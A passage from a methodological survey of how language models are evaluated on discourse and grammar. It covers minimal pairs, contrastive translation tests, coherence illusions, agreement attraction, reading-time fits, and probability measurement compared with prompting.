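A translation model gives a probability to a German text given the English one, so a researcher can compare the probabilities of the two German texts. "Er" is wrong here because "Tasse", the German word for the cup, is feminine. This would be a poor item in a purely German test because "er" also means "he". The text with "er" could be about a man from Vienna whom the speaker mentioned earlier, and a higher probability for it might only reflect that reading. The English "it" rules this out. Both translations are attempts to say the same thing, and one contains an error. This meets Hu and colleagues' condition for a minimal pair, which the texts about John's dog could not meet.

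Rachel Bawden and colleagues built a hand-written set of such contrasts for English and French in 2018. The same English sentence appears with different preceding sentences, so that each pronoun is right in one context and wrong in another. In German, replacing "Tasse" with "Becher" would make "Er" correct. A system that ignores the context gives the same answer both times, so it scores exactly 50% even if it prefers the more common pronoun. ContraPro, from the same year, applies the idea to 12,000 English–German examples from film subtitles. The correct translation of "it" is "er", "sie" and "es" equally often, so a system that always chooses "es" gets a third right.

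The control has limits. If the English text mentions two things that "it" could refer to, the test has to rely on a human translator's decision about which one is meant. The control also works only where the target language forces a distinction, so it suits pronouns but helps little with a shuffled story. Finally, the researcher supplies both translations, so a system can prefer the right one without being likely to produce it.

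## What if human readers accept the continuation that theory rules out?

Theory rules out using "it" to refer to a cake that Michael only wants to bake, but this constraint is less firm than the German grammar rule that determines whether "er" can stand for "Tasse". Readers try to make sense of a text, and sometimes they find a reading that the theory excludes. They have little room to do this with agreement errors, since hardly any earlier sentence could make "The woman play the guitar" acceptable.

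Schuster and Linzen give the example "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote." By the usual rule, the negated sentence introduces no mistake, so "it" has nothing to refer to. But the first sentence can also mean that Mary overlooked a particular mistake, and then the second sentence is fine. Linguists call "a mistake" in this reading a specific indefinite. Schuster and Linzen largely ignore such readings because listeners generally don't arrive at them without further context. In a discourse item, however, the second sentence is further context, and it gives the reader a good reason to reinterpret the first.

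How easily readers accept the continuation depends on the verb. If Mary didn't find a mistake, a later "it" can refer to a mistake she missed. If Michael didn't bake a cake, "it" has to refer to a cake that somebody else baked, which takes more imagination. The rule excludes "it" after both sentences, so only human judgments can show that one item is odder than the other.

Researchers can also use agreement items to detect inattentive participants. Zhu and colleagues mixed the 22 discourse items that each person judged with 44 pairs from BLiMP, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 90% of the BLiMP pairs right. The discourse items couldn't serve this purpose, because a participant who gives the unexpected answer may be careless or may have noticed something that the theory missed.

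### The cake and the noisy rat

In Schuster and Linzen's first experiment, people often accepted the supposedly odd continuation after modals and "doubt". On several of these items, they chose to refer back to the thing mentioned, such as a cake, at least as often as when the context had actually introduced it.

Participants' comments and choices suggest two reasons. One is that some participants took "was" for a grammatical slip. After "Michael wants to bake a cake", they accepted "and it was the best thing at the picnic" as if it said "it will be the best thing at the picnic". With "will", the continuation describes the cake in the future Michael hopes for, which the theory allows. These participants therefore departed from the theory only in correcting the sentence before judging it.

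With "doubt", people seem to have made sense of the text as it stood. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many chose "It is very noisy at night", presumably because the noise is a reason to doubt that she got one. On this reading, the speaker has in mind a particular kind of rat, or even a particular rat, and "it" can refer to that. The theory therefore seems wrong to rule out this continuation.

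The first case should also affect a model's score. On Hu and colleagues' account of messages and errors, a faulty sentence gets its probability from the message people were trying to express. "It was the best thing at the picnic" is one error away from a good continuation, so even a model that correctly tracks the cakes in the discourse may give it a fair amount of probability.

Schuster and Linzen argue that the models' chance-level scores on the "doubt" items don't reflect the same uncertainty that people show, because models and people differed on individual items. Comparing individual items is the right test, but ten judgments per context are too few to rank the items reliably. If seven of ten people prefer a continuation, the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from about 40% to 89%.

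In the second experiment, which put a dog and a cat in one context, people chose as the theory predicts, so the problem seems to have been the first set of items more than the theory. But the new task was easier. Someone who has to choose between an animal that exists and one that doesn't will pick the one that exists, even if they would have accepted the other on its own. The experiment shows only which continuation is better, but that is enough for comparing probabilities.

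### The farmer who also feeds his cow

In Zhu and colleagues' study, people mostly followed the theory when the sentence after a conditional was "It is a big one". When that sentence began with "he", their preference went against the theory. They preferred "If the farmer owns a cow, he beats it. He also feeds it" to the version without "if", although there may be no cow to feed. The models still preferred the version without "if".

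Zhu and colleagues propose that readers extend the "if" over the next sentence, so that it means "if he owns a cow, he also feeds it". They call this telescoping, a term they take from the linguist Craige Roberts, and suggest that it comes less naturally with "It is a big one". A second possible cause they mention is that the farmer is the subject of the first sentence and so the most natural person to keep talking about.

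The wording of the continuation supports both ideas. "He" refers to the farmer, who exists whether or not he owns a cow, so only the final "it" breaks a rule. By then, "also" has given the reader a cue to add feeding to the things the farmer does if he has a cow. "It is a big one" describes one particular cow and is much harder to fit into a hypothetical situation. A continuation such as "He fed it this morning" would test this, since it reports a single event and should block telescoping. If people still preferred the conditional version, something else would have to explain their preference.

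The models are right by the theory's standard, but by the standard of human judgments they have missed a reading that most people find natural. Part of the disagreement between people and models may also come from the measures, since people chose directly between two texts, while the models' score was a difference of differences.

### An apple that Megan did not eat

Sometimes people accept a text because they have misremembered it. The word "again" presupposes that something of the same kind has happened before, so if Megan ate a pear yesterday, "Megan again ate an apple" is odd. Readers may not notice the oddity if the text has also mentioned an apple that somebody else ate, or one that Megan didn't eat. Psycholinguists call this a coherence illusion.

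Kloostra, Nouwen and Dotlacil, in *Coherence illusions and failed binding in discourse processing*, tested Dutch readers on short texts in which two people each did something and the last sentence said that one of them did something "again". People read the critical words more slowly and rated the text lower if that person's earlier action didn't match the one in the last sentence. In these mismatched texts, reading tended to be faster and ratings higher if the other person's earlier action did match, although the text was just as incoherent.

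*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on materials of this kind, using three sets of Dutch texts that psycholinguists had written for experiments with people. The first set has 36 stories in four versions, 144 texts in all. In one story, Megan finds a bowl of fruit in a hotel, eats a yellow apple or pear, and doesn't eat a green apple or pear. The next morning she "again" eats an apple. The second set has 36 stories in eight versions, 288 texts in all, about two people, such as a manager and an assistant. Half of the texts mention the relevant person's action first and half mention it second. The third set tests "too", as in "They have an acquaintance who is also a businessman".

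The ten models ranged from Dutch versions of GPT-2 to multilingual models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Six had been built for Dutch and four were multilingual. For two of the Dutch models, the study reports the surprisal of the whole phrase "an apple" in the last sentence. GEITje has 7 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo has 125 million. These are the averages for the 36 stories of the first set:

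| What Megan did first | Mentions of "apple" | Does "again" fit? | GEITje | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ate an apple, didn't eat an apple | 2 | yes | 3.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| ate an apple, didn't eat a pear | 1 | yes | 4.7 bits | 7.1 bits |
| ate a pear, didn't eat an apple | 1 | no | 8.5 bits | 8.1 bits |
| ate a pear, didn't eat a pear | 0 | no | 17.4 bits | 13.3 bits |

All ten models ranked the four versions in this order, and the differences were significant. The third row is the coherence illusion. Its text is incoherent, yet "an apple" is far less surprising there than in the last row, both for the models and for people. Takmaz and colleagues conclude that models have coherence illusions too.

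The second column suggests another explanation. Surprisal falls as the number of earlier apples rises, and a model that only expected words to recur would put the rows in almost the same order. Takmaz and colleagues cite work by Niu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models give higher probability to words that have occurred in the prompt, even if those words are irrelevant or make the result factually wrong. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. Takmaz and colleagues also cite Jiang and colleagues, who showed that adding a few words before a factual question can change a model's answer.

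The two middle rows distinguish the explanations because each mentions one apple and one pear, but Megan ate the apple only in the second. A mere preference for repeated words wouldn't favor either row. GEITje's surprisal differs by 3.9 bits between these rows and GPT-Neo's by 0.9 bits, so what Megan did had some effect on both models' predictions. A preference for recently mentioned words can't explain this, since the apple is nearer to the last sentence in the third row, where "an apple" is more surprising. But the mere mention of an apple has a larger effect. Between the third and fourth rows, neither of which is coherent, surprisal differs by 8.9 bits for GEITje and 5.2 bits for GPT-Neo.

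With two people in the story, the difference in surprisal between the one-mention versions was 3.6 bits for GEITje and only 0.1 for GPT-Neo. The smaller model's surprisal barely depended on who had eaten the apple, although its overall ordering was the same as the larger model's. With "too", the Dutch models gave the one-mention versions similar surprisals. This is hard to interpret because the study scored only the first token of the critical word, and the two nouns in the sample item are "businessman" and "businesswoman". If the Dutch words share their first token, the score leaves out the part that differs.

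Repetition may also explain another result from Takmaz and colleagues. They switched off 25 attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier words to later ones, in a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2. Surprisal changed in the first three versions but not in the fourth. They interpret these heads as tracking what "again" refers back to, including in the illusory cases. But heads that only make earlier words more likely to recur would give the same result, because the fourth version is the only one that doesn't mention an apple earlier.

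They also trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states to tell the four versions apart. Its best accuracy was 72%, against 25% for guessing. A probe that detected only how many apples the text mentioned would identify the first and last versions every time and guess between the middle two, giving an accuracy of 75%. So this result doesn't show that the model encodes coherence.

Repetition affects other measures of discourse in the same way. Lin and Zeldes (2026), in *Expect the Unexpected?*, placed the name of one thing from a document before each of its sentences and measured how much this lowered their surprisal. Names of things central to the document lowered it more than names of minor ones. But in their example, the prompts "Discrimination:" and "Psychologists:" come before the same sentence, which contains the word "discrimination" but doesn't mention psychologists. Leaving out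 sentences that contain the prompt word would show how much of the effect remains.

Schuster and Linzen's items largely avoid the problem. "John owns a dog" and "John doesn't own a dog" both mention a dog once, and so do the items with a dog and a cat, whichever animal comes first.

### Does surprisal match how people read the texts?

Takmaz and colleagues compared the surprisal of GEITje and GPT-Neo with the eye movements of people who had read the "again" texts. In both sets of stories, people spent longer on the critical words when surprisal was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in surprisal went with about 7 to 14% more total reading time on those words, depending on the model and the set. The only exception among the twelve comparisons was between GPT-Neo's surprisal and the duration of the first fixation (the eye's first landing on the words) in the two-person stories (p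 = 0.10).

This agreement comes largely from the design of the experiment, which makes some versions harder for models and people alike. When the researchers added the version of each text to the statistical model, GEITje's surprisal no longer predicted any of the three measures in the Megan stories, while GPT-Neo's still predicted two. GEITje distinguishes coherent from incoherent texts more sharply than GPT-Neo, but its surprisal didn't match the remaining variation in reading times more closely.

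The human data also disagree among themselves. The table compares the human results from Kloostra and colleagues with the theory and with the surprisals that Takmaz and colleagues report. "The rival" is the action that doesn't count, such as the assistant's when the last sentence is about the manager:

| Comparison | Theory | Human ratings | Human reading | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Again" fits, against doesn't fit | first is better | first rated higher | first read faster | first less surprising |
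| Doesn't fit: rival matches, against doesn't match | equally odd | first tended to be higher | first tended to be faster | first less surprising |
| Fits: rival matches, against doesn't match | equally good | first rated lower | first read faster | first less surprising |

In the last row, people read the text with two apples faster but then rated it lower. The models match the reading times there but not the ratings, so a researcher who used only one measure would find a match or a mismatch depending on which one they chose.

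Even the reading times depend on the measure. When the time spent going back to earlier text was included, a matching rival had opposite effects in the two kinds of text. Where "again" didn't fit, people took 1 to 12% longer to get past the critical words if the rival matched, and where it did fit, they took 8 to 17% less time. Kloostra and colleagues note that readers went back more when exactly one of the two actions matched, whether or not the text was coherent. They attribute this to failed binding, in which readers remember the people and the actions but are unsure who did what. The two versions that each mention the apple once are therefore the informative ones for human readers as well.

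### When a mistake counts as a pass

Some tests require a model to make the mistakes that people make. In "The waitress who sat near the girls were unhappy", the verb should be "was". People read the wrong verb faster after "girls" than after "girl", because the nearby plural makes "were" seem less wrong. Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction. It depends partly on discourse, as Kim and Xiang showed in a reading experiment in 2024:

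| Ungrammatical sentence | Do people show attraction? |
|---|---|
| The waitress who sat near the girls were unhappy. | yes |
| The waitress, who sat near the girls, were unhappy. | no |
| The musicians who the reviewer praise highly will win a Grammy. | yes |
| The musicians, who the reviewer praise highly, will win a Grammy. | yes |

The commas turn the clause about the girls into an aside, or appositive clause, and readers no longer mistake the girls for the subject of the main sentence. In the last sentence the commas make no such difference, because the plural noun, "the musicians", is what the whole sentence is about.

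Kim and Davis (2025), in *Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects*, ran these sentences on 25 models and set three tests. Attraction had to be weaker with commas in the waitress sentences. It had to be present with and without commas in the musician sentences, and equally strong in the stricter form of the test. It had to be absent from grammatical sentences, as it is in people. No model passed all three. Four models, all with at most 2.7 billion parameters, passed the first two in their stricter form. Most of the larger models, and all six that developers had tuned to follow instructions, showed attraction to "the girls" with or without the commas.

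Kim and Davis suggest that the models closest to people tended to be small or trained on dialogue. The results did not change steadily with size, however. The GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters passed the first two tests, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model failed the first. Three models trained on dialogue distinguished between the waitress sentences but also lost the attraction in the musician sentences, so they may have been reacting to commas.

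The third test may be too strict for a measure based on probabilities. For example, a model might give "was" a probability of 0.200 and "were" 0.001 after "girl", but give "were" 0.004 after "girls". If the extra 0.003 comes from "was", the probability of "was" falls to 0.197. The surprisal of "were" then drops by 2 bits, and that of "was" rises by about 0.02. This is nearly the human pattern, but a test that only checks whether the change differs from zero could still detect the 0.02 and fail the model. Kim and Davis acknowledge that they recorded only whether an effect was present. The size of the effect would show whether the models really differ from people here.

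A model that always tracked the subject perfectly would show no attraction and would fail the first two tests. It would be more accurate about grammar than a model that shows attraction, but a worse account of how people read.

### Which model reads most like a person?

Agreement and "again" tests use sentences built to cause difficulty. Reading times for ordinary text allow a broader comparison, and larger models can predict them less accurately than smaller ones. Up to about 2018, better language models predicted reading times better. Later studies found that this held only up to a point, about two billion words of training text for one family of models.

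One explanation is that large models predict rare words, especially nouns and adjectives, better than people do, and so underestimate the time people spend on them. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), Michaelov and Levy propose another, that reading times follow simple statistics about one to three neighbouring words. In eye-tracking data from 470 readers, surprisals based on the frequency of single words and word pairs correlated best with reading time, and those based on longer sequences did worse. During training, the neural models' surprisals also matched reading times best at about the point where they most resembled these simple ones. Michaelov and Levy argue that this is plausible because readers look at an average word for less than 250 milliseconds and have to plan their next eye movement before they have fully worked out what the sentence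 means.

Two later studies show that the finding depends on the texts. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking data. The numbers show how much surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time. They are comparable only within a row, because the datasets differ greatly in size:

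| Texts | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1216 | 2219 | 2506 | 2610 | 2642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

For the novel, the fit improved steadily with model size. For the news reports and encyclopedia passages, it peaked at a small or middling size and then got worse. Resemblance to simple word statistics explained this decline but not the pattern for the novel. Zhu, Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should not generalise about model size from one set of texts. Their largest model is still tiny by current standards, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well a frontier model would fit.

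Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, found a second exception in a large English dataset released in 2025, where the medium-sized GPT-2 predicted reading times better than the small one. They mainly wanted to know how much earlier text a model needs, so they limited GPT-2 to between 1 and 1,023 preceding tokens. Below about 20 tokens, the fit often peaked at 2 to 4, which agrees with the idea that readers rely on neighbouring words. But the best fit overall came with roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, at least for texts that long.

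To find out what the longer context contributes, they replaced every mention of a recurring person or thing in it with a pronoun. "Only Blue Throat stayed where he was" became "Only he stayed where he was". The text remained fluent, but a reader could no longer tell who was who. As a control, they did the same to people and things mentioned only once, which changed about as many tokens. Replacing the recurring mentions reduced the predictive power of GPT-2's surprisal by 16.5% to 42.4%, depending on the dataset and measure. This reduction was larger than the control's in the longer texts, but no different in the shortest ones, which had about 60 tokens.

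Kajikawa and colleagues attribute the loss to coreference, but their manipulation also removes repeated words. If a story mentions a buffalo hunter five times, replacing the earlier mentions with "he" makes the word "hunter" less predictable the next time it appears. The control doesn't cover this, because it uses things that occur only once and so have no repetitions to lose. Replacing the earlier mentions with different descriptions, such as "the stranger" or "the tall man", would remove the repetition and preserve the reference.

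### Theory, judgments or reading times?

The theory's prediction is useful because a researcher can write it down before the experiment and apply it to sentences that nobody has judged. The theory also gives a reason for each answer, which helps in designing controls. But these theories are meant to explain what speakers find acceptable. If most people accept "He also feeds it" after a conditional, even when they have time to think, that is evidence against the theory's prediction, and a model shouldn't gain or lose points for following that prediction.

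Human judgments are therefore the better standard for whether an item works, provided they are collected carefully. People need enough time to notice that it was a pear. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish real disagreement from noise, and five or ten judgments are too few. It also helps to ask participants to explain their answers, which is how Schuster and Linzen learned that some of them had corrected a tense. Items on which people remain divided are still useful. The model's preference should be weaker on these than on the clear items, and researchers can report them separately instead of scoring them as right or wrong.

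Reading times suit a different question, whether a model is a good account of how people process text. Here, coherence illusions and agreement attraction count in a model's favour, provided it shows them for the same reason people do. A model that assigns low surprisal to "an apple" because the word has appeared before matches the human readers in the second row of the comparison above, but the effect of repetition may be all they have in common.

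Reading times on ordinary text are a poor standard for judging whether a model follows a discourse. A model that saw only the previous word could predict reading times well on a page of news, even though it would give "apple" the same surprisal after "an" in all four versions of Megan's story. Michaelov and Levy similarly note that natural texts are usually coherent and rarely contain the difficulties that psycholinguists build into their materials.

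## Do the scores predict what a model writes or answers?

Reading times show how closely a model's probabilities match people's expectations, but most users of a language model care about the text it writes. A minimal pair measures this only indirectly, because the researcher chooses both texts and the model may be unlikely to write either. Suppose that after "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", a model assigns a probability of one in ten billion to "The dog follows him wherever he goes" and two in ten billion to "The cat follows him wherever he goes". The model fails the item, but it would hardly ever write either sentence, and its likely continuations may all be about the dog. Another model could pass the item and still often write other sentences about the cat, such as "The cat sleeps all day".

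### Many verbs instead of one

Agreement tests have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the researcher picks the verbs. A model may inflect those verbs correctly and others wrongly, or the reverse. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, devised one score for how well a model inflects verbs in general and another for how well it inflects the verbs it is likely to write. Their example has two verbs after "The keys to the cabinet", here with invented probabilities that produce the paper's scores:

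| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form | Does the model prefer the correct form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.55 | is: 0.10 | yes |
| exist | exist: 0.15 | exists: 0.20 | no |

An ordinary test that happened to use only "be" would give this model a score of 1. The equally weighted score counts every verb alike, so the model gets 0.5. The model-weighted score is the share of the probability that goes to correct forms:

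model-weighted score = Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(wrong form)]

The probabilities of the four forms add up to 1, and the two correct forms have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.15. If the model writes one of the four, it will therefore write a correct one 70% of the time (0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70).

Newman and colleagues collected 3,562 English verbs and kept those whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens for the model, which left 1,265 for GPT-2. They put them into the sentence templates of Marvin and Linzen and of BLiMP. The largest GPT-2 scored as follows:

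| Sentences | Ordinary test | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Prepositional phrase before the verb | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Agreement inside a clause after a verb like "said" | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Object relative clause before the verb | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| BLiMP | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The equally weighted score is lowest in every row, so the few verbs in the original templates had made GPT-2 look more reliable than it was. Newman and colleagues conclude that the models nevertheless write correct verbs with high probability. This is generous for GPT-2 on BLiMP, where 18% of the probability went to wrong forms, but some of that 18% may not be error. For example, "The officer experience" looks wrong but could be the start of "The officer experience is overwhelming". This ambiguity disappears when a phrase separates the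 subject from the verb.

The models did better on verbs to which they gave higher probability. In sentences with an object relative clause, one version of BERT preferred the correct form for over 94% of the verbs in the most probable 90% of its distribution, but for under 80% of those in the least probable 0.001%. People often generate text from a model by sampling only from its more probable words. Sampling from the top 60% of BERT's distribution would produce a correct form 97% of the time, compared with 91% for the whole distribution.

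The choice of verbs can also make a model look worse. For the item "The senators that the skater", the ordinary test used "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT scored 0.67 because it gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". Its most probable verbs were "meets" (0.20), "encounters" (0.057) and "sees" (0.057), all correct. But the incorrect forms "meet", "encounter" and "see" had a combined probability of 0.090, so BERT would get these three verbs wrong about 22% of the time. The ordinary test doesn't measure this error rate either, because it records only which form is more probable.

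### Pairs a model would not write

Newman and colleagues could list the verbs, but nobody can list every translation of a sentence or every way to continue a story. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) instead made the pairs resemble what a model writes. To show why this matters, they tested two hypotheses about English–German translation systems that they had good reason to think false. One was that the systems constantly use the vague noun "Ding" ("thing"). The other was that the systems use the genitive after prepositions that take the dative, as some German speakers do when they try too hard to be correct. Both errors are very rare in real machine translations.

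To test the first hypothesis, they took human translations and replaced a random noun with "Ding" ("thing"). In a sentence about the Prague stock market falling, for example, "gegen Geschäftsschluss" ("towards close of business") became "gegen Ding" ("towards thing"). A system passes if it gives the original translation the higher score. They also tested dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause, two errors that translation systems do make.

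They compared ordinary systems with distilled ones, which are smaller systems trained on the output of larger ones. They also made a second version of each test, in which the correct translation came from a commercial translation system instead of a person. The table gives the percentage of items passed, averaged over three training runs:

| Error | Ordinary system, human text | Ordinary system, machine text | Distilled system, human text | Distilled system, machine text |
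|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Missing "un-" | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

The distilled systems failed 8.8% of the genitive items that used human text, but they hardly ever write the incorrect genitives in their own translations. They were trained only on machine-written translations, so human translations are unfamiliar to them, and how they rank two unfamiliar texts is weak evidence of what they write.

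Vamvas and Sennrich measured this unfamiliarity as the gap in log probability per token between the system's own best translation and the better member of each pair. For the distilled systems on the genitive items, the gap was 2.7 with human text and 1.1 with machine text.

The machine versions may also have been easier. Vamvas and Sennrich kept only translations they could check against the human ones, which reduced the genitive items from 3,404 to 635. They accept that this probably removed some difficult cases, which they consider desirable in a test of likely output. Filtering can't explain the improvement on "Ding", though, because both versions of that test have about 18,650 items. Every system also still failed more than 12% of the items with a missing clause, so the real errors remained visible.

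Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a system will write, and human-written pairs for testing how it handles unusual text. The recommendation also applies to contrastive pronoun tests for translation, where a system may rank the right pronoun first even though it is unlikely to write the surrounding sentence. The recommendation is harder to follow for stories and conversations, because there is no source text to translate again.

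### Reading what the model writes

Researchers can also let the model continue the text and read the result. Schuster and Linzen did this with GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, using the contexts of their second experiment, which mention two things but introduce only one. They worried that a model might fail a pair because both continuations were very unlikely, so they sampled one sentence for each context. Each sentence began with "The", which made the models refer back to the context much more often. A linguistics student who didn't know the study's purpose marked which of the two things, if any, each sentence referred to.

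After a context in which Carolyn wrote a letter but no card, GPT-3 continued with a sentence about the length of the letter. After one in which Chris knitted a hat but failed to knit a bag, it wrote "The bag is not stuffed". The overall results were:

| Model | Refers to the thing that exists | Refers to the thing that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 43.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3 | 52.3% | 21.1% |

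Both models referred to the existing thing about twice as often or more, so the context influenced what they wrote. Some of the errors in the pair test involved sentences that the models would sometimes produce.

Across the design's 256 contexts, the percentages correspond to 57 references to missing things for GPT-2 XL and 54 for GPT-3. GPT-3 had done clearly better on the pairs, but this difference of three sentences is well within chance. The comparison is also less direct because Schuster and Linzen used different sampling settings for the two models. GPT-2 XL chose each word from its 40 most probable words, while GPT-3 used a setting that makes probable words even more probable.

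The figures of 21% and 22% are not error rates for ordinary writing, because the models had to begin their continuations with "The". They may also include acceptable sentences, because the student marked what each sentence referred to, not whether it was odd, and a quarter of the contexts contain a modal. For example, "The hat would go with her coat" is fine after "Mary wants to buy a hat". A second judgment, on whether each continuation makes sense, would separate these cases from the bag example.

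### Asking the model

Many researchers ask a model which of two sentences is better. This matches how people use chat systems, but a model may give the wrong answer because it can't handle the question, even if it gives the better sentence a higher probability. For example, Katzir's 2023 argument against language models as theories of human language rested on asking ChatGPT to compare two sentences.

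Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurement with prompting on the same items. The direct method compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", for example. The prompting method puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compares the same two probabilities there. A model that answered perfectly would give the same result both ways.

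"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model for a judgment. It uses three wordings of the question and four tasks, ranging from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. The models were three sizes of Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every case. The two methods agreed less as the question became less like predicting the next word.

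When Hu and Levy asked about grammar, the models did better if they were shown both sentences than if they were shown one at a time. On sentence pairs, prompting scored clearly higher than probability only in a small Chinese test, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.8 by prompting and 0.6 by probability. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer correctly is weak evidence that it lacks a rule. They gave the models no worked examples, which might have helped, and tested no chat models.

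He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, added a third method, a probe trained on the hidden state at each sentence's last token. They used Llama and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On syntax, the probe scored 97%, asking the model scored 56.1%, and comparing probabilities fell in between. They interpret the probe's score as the model's real competence and the other two scores as its performance, which may fall short of competence.

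The probe's scores are weaker evidence than this suggests, because it was trained on labelled sentences from the same datasets it was tested on, and a rule as simple as "choose the sentence without the word 'ever'" solves some BLiMP sets. The team lowered a probe's score if it also did well when random numbers replaced the hidden states, but random numbers carry no information about whether a sentence contains "ever", so this control can't detect such a rule. The comparison between the base models and their chat versions is more informative, because it uses the same kind of probe for both. Chat training significantly improved the answers to questions about grammar but left the probe's scores almost unchanged.

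More recent work suggests that Hu and Levy's conclusion about small models doesn't carry over to large ones. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using eight ways of asking about grammar. Comparing probabilities was more accurate than asking for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for models with 70 billion or more.

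Even where both methods were accurate, they often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged about 0.25. If each method is right on 90 of 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.25 means that both are wrong on only about three pairs, and each is wrong alone on about seven.

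Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. They found no such advantage. They conclude that models have grammatical knowledge that they can use in answers, but that it is distinct from the knowledge behind their word probabilities.

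### When the answer depends on the order

A model may also choose an answer by its position. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) asked 19 open models which sentence in each of 1,444 pairs, labelled A and B, was standard Ukrainian. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order. Ten models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of the pairs, so they almost always named the same letter. The four models that chose the same sentence on more than 60% of the pairs had all been tuned to follow instructions.

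They scored each answer by the difference in log probability between the two letters, averaged over both orders. An invented example shows what this does for a model that favours "A" by 3 and the correct sentence by 1:

| Correct sentence | Preference for the correct sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| is A | 1 + 3 = 4 | A, correct |
| is B | 1 − 3 = −2 | A, wrong |
| Average | 1 | counts as correct |

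Babarytskyi and colleagues argue that the accuracy of such a model reflects its preference for a position and not its knowledge of grammar. This is true of a single answer, but averaging the model's probabilities over the two orders cancels a constant preference for "A". One base model with 12 billion parameters scored 84.6% on this average, although it chose the same sentence in both orders for only 19% of the pairs. A preference for one letter could not produce that score, so the model's probabilities must contain information about the sentences. If only the chosen letters were counted, the model would get one answer right and one wrong for most pairs and score close to chance.

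Five of the six models tested before and after instruction tuning had lower probability scores afterwards, and the smallest Llama fell from 68.4% to 57.8%. Training it to answer questions may have moved its probabilities away from those of ordinary text.

Comparing probabilities and asking the model can also give different results because they test different things. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name when addressing someone, so a speaker should call a man named Oleh "Olezhe". Multilingual models gave the plain name the higher probability in more than 90% of pairs. One model adapted to Ukrainian chose the standard sentence in 98.6% of all pairs when asked, but its probabilities favoured the standard form of address in only 58% of the pairs that tested it. A model can thus identify the standard form and still be likely to write the other, just as a person can know a rule of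 formal grammar and ignore it in conversation.

### Who can see the probabilities?

Some services give no token probabilities, and others report them only for the words the model chooses, which is not enough to score a pair. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's service gave no token probabilities for its chat models. In 2023, OpenAI also stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

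Song and colleagues reported in 2025 that most commercial models did not give researchers the necessary access to probabilities. In November 2026, Babarytskyi and colleagues described prompting as the only option for closed models available only through an interface. Access depends on the model and the provider can withdraw it, so researchers have to check the current documentation before they design a study around probabilities. Researchers in the discourse studies had to question GPT-4o and GPT-5 because they lacked this access.

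A partial remedy is to test some open models with both methods, questioning them and scoring the same items by probability. If the results are similar, the closed model's answers are easier to interpret, although it may still behave differently. If the results differ, the closed model's answers can't stand in for probabilities.

Open models can also fail to return usable probabilities. On the hardware that Babarytskyi and colleagues used, three models with 12 billion parameters returned an error value instead of a probability for all 1,444 pairs. A program that only compared the two values in each pair would have marked every pair as a failure.

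*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* asks the model for a rating, for example from 1 to 5, and measures the surprisal of each number instead of letting the model write an answer. The number with the lowest surprisal is the preferred rating, and the spread of probability over the other numbers shows how uncertain the model is. This method needs the probabilities of only a few answers, but the result still depends on how the model handles the question. It also depends on the form of the answer, because a model may split its probability between different ways of writing the same thing, such as "Paris" and "PARIS".

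### Prompted tests of discourse

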